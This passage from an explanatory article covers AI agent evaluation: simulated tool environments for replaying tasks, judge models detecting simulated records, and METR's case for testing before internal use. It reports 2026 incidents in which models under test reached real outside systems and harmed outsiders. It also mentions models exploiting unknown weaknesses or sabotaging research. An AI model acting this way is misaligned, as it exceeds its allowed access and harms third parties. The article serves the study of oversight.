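OpenAI simulates the tools. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4 and had the next model, GPT-5.5, redo the last part of each. Whenever GPT-5.5 tried to use a tool, a second language model generated the result. This second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool results. It also had read-only access to real network services.

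The researchers then showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

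These results suggest that a company can test agents fairly realistically without letting them act on real systems. But the original record is less useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, and the simulator has no example to follow when a model finds an unknown weakness, as OpenAI's did.

### When a test counts as deployment

If deployment means operation with real effects, the tests that reached outside systems were deployments, whatever the evaluators had intended. The evaluators at the UK institute knew that the system could affect things outside the test, but Anthropic's staff thought that it couldn't in theirs, so they had no reason to limit the possible harm.

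Live tests therefore need limits on exposure, just as a public release does. In the institute's test, about one run in five affected outsiders. At that rate, evaluators who reviewed each run before starting the next would find the first such run after about five on average and could stop there. Anthropic has also introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

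One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was a research model the company did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A safety review tied to public release might never have covered it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticised reliance on such reviews in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), arguing that checks before release suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Employees may misuse it, thieves may steal it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research.

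METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary but recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before a model is widely used inside the company. It also wants companies to forecast the abilities of future models, monitor internal use and disclose more about unreleased models. The 2026 incidents support this argument as it applies to agents, since several models harmed outsiders with no public user involved.

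Deployment Simulation can help at this earlier stage, because a company can replay its staff's past tasks with a new model before giving staff access to it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. Replays don't protect against theft. A thief who has copied a model can run it without the company's filter, so the company has to secure the model from the moment it exists.
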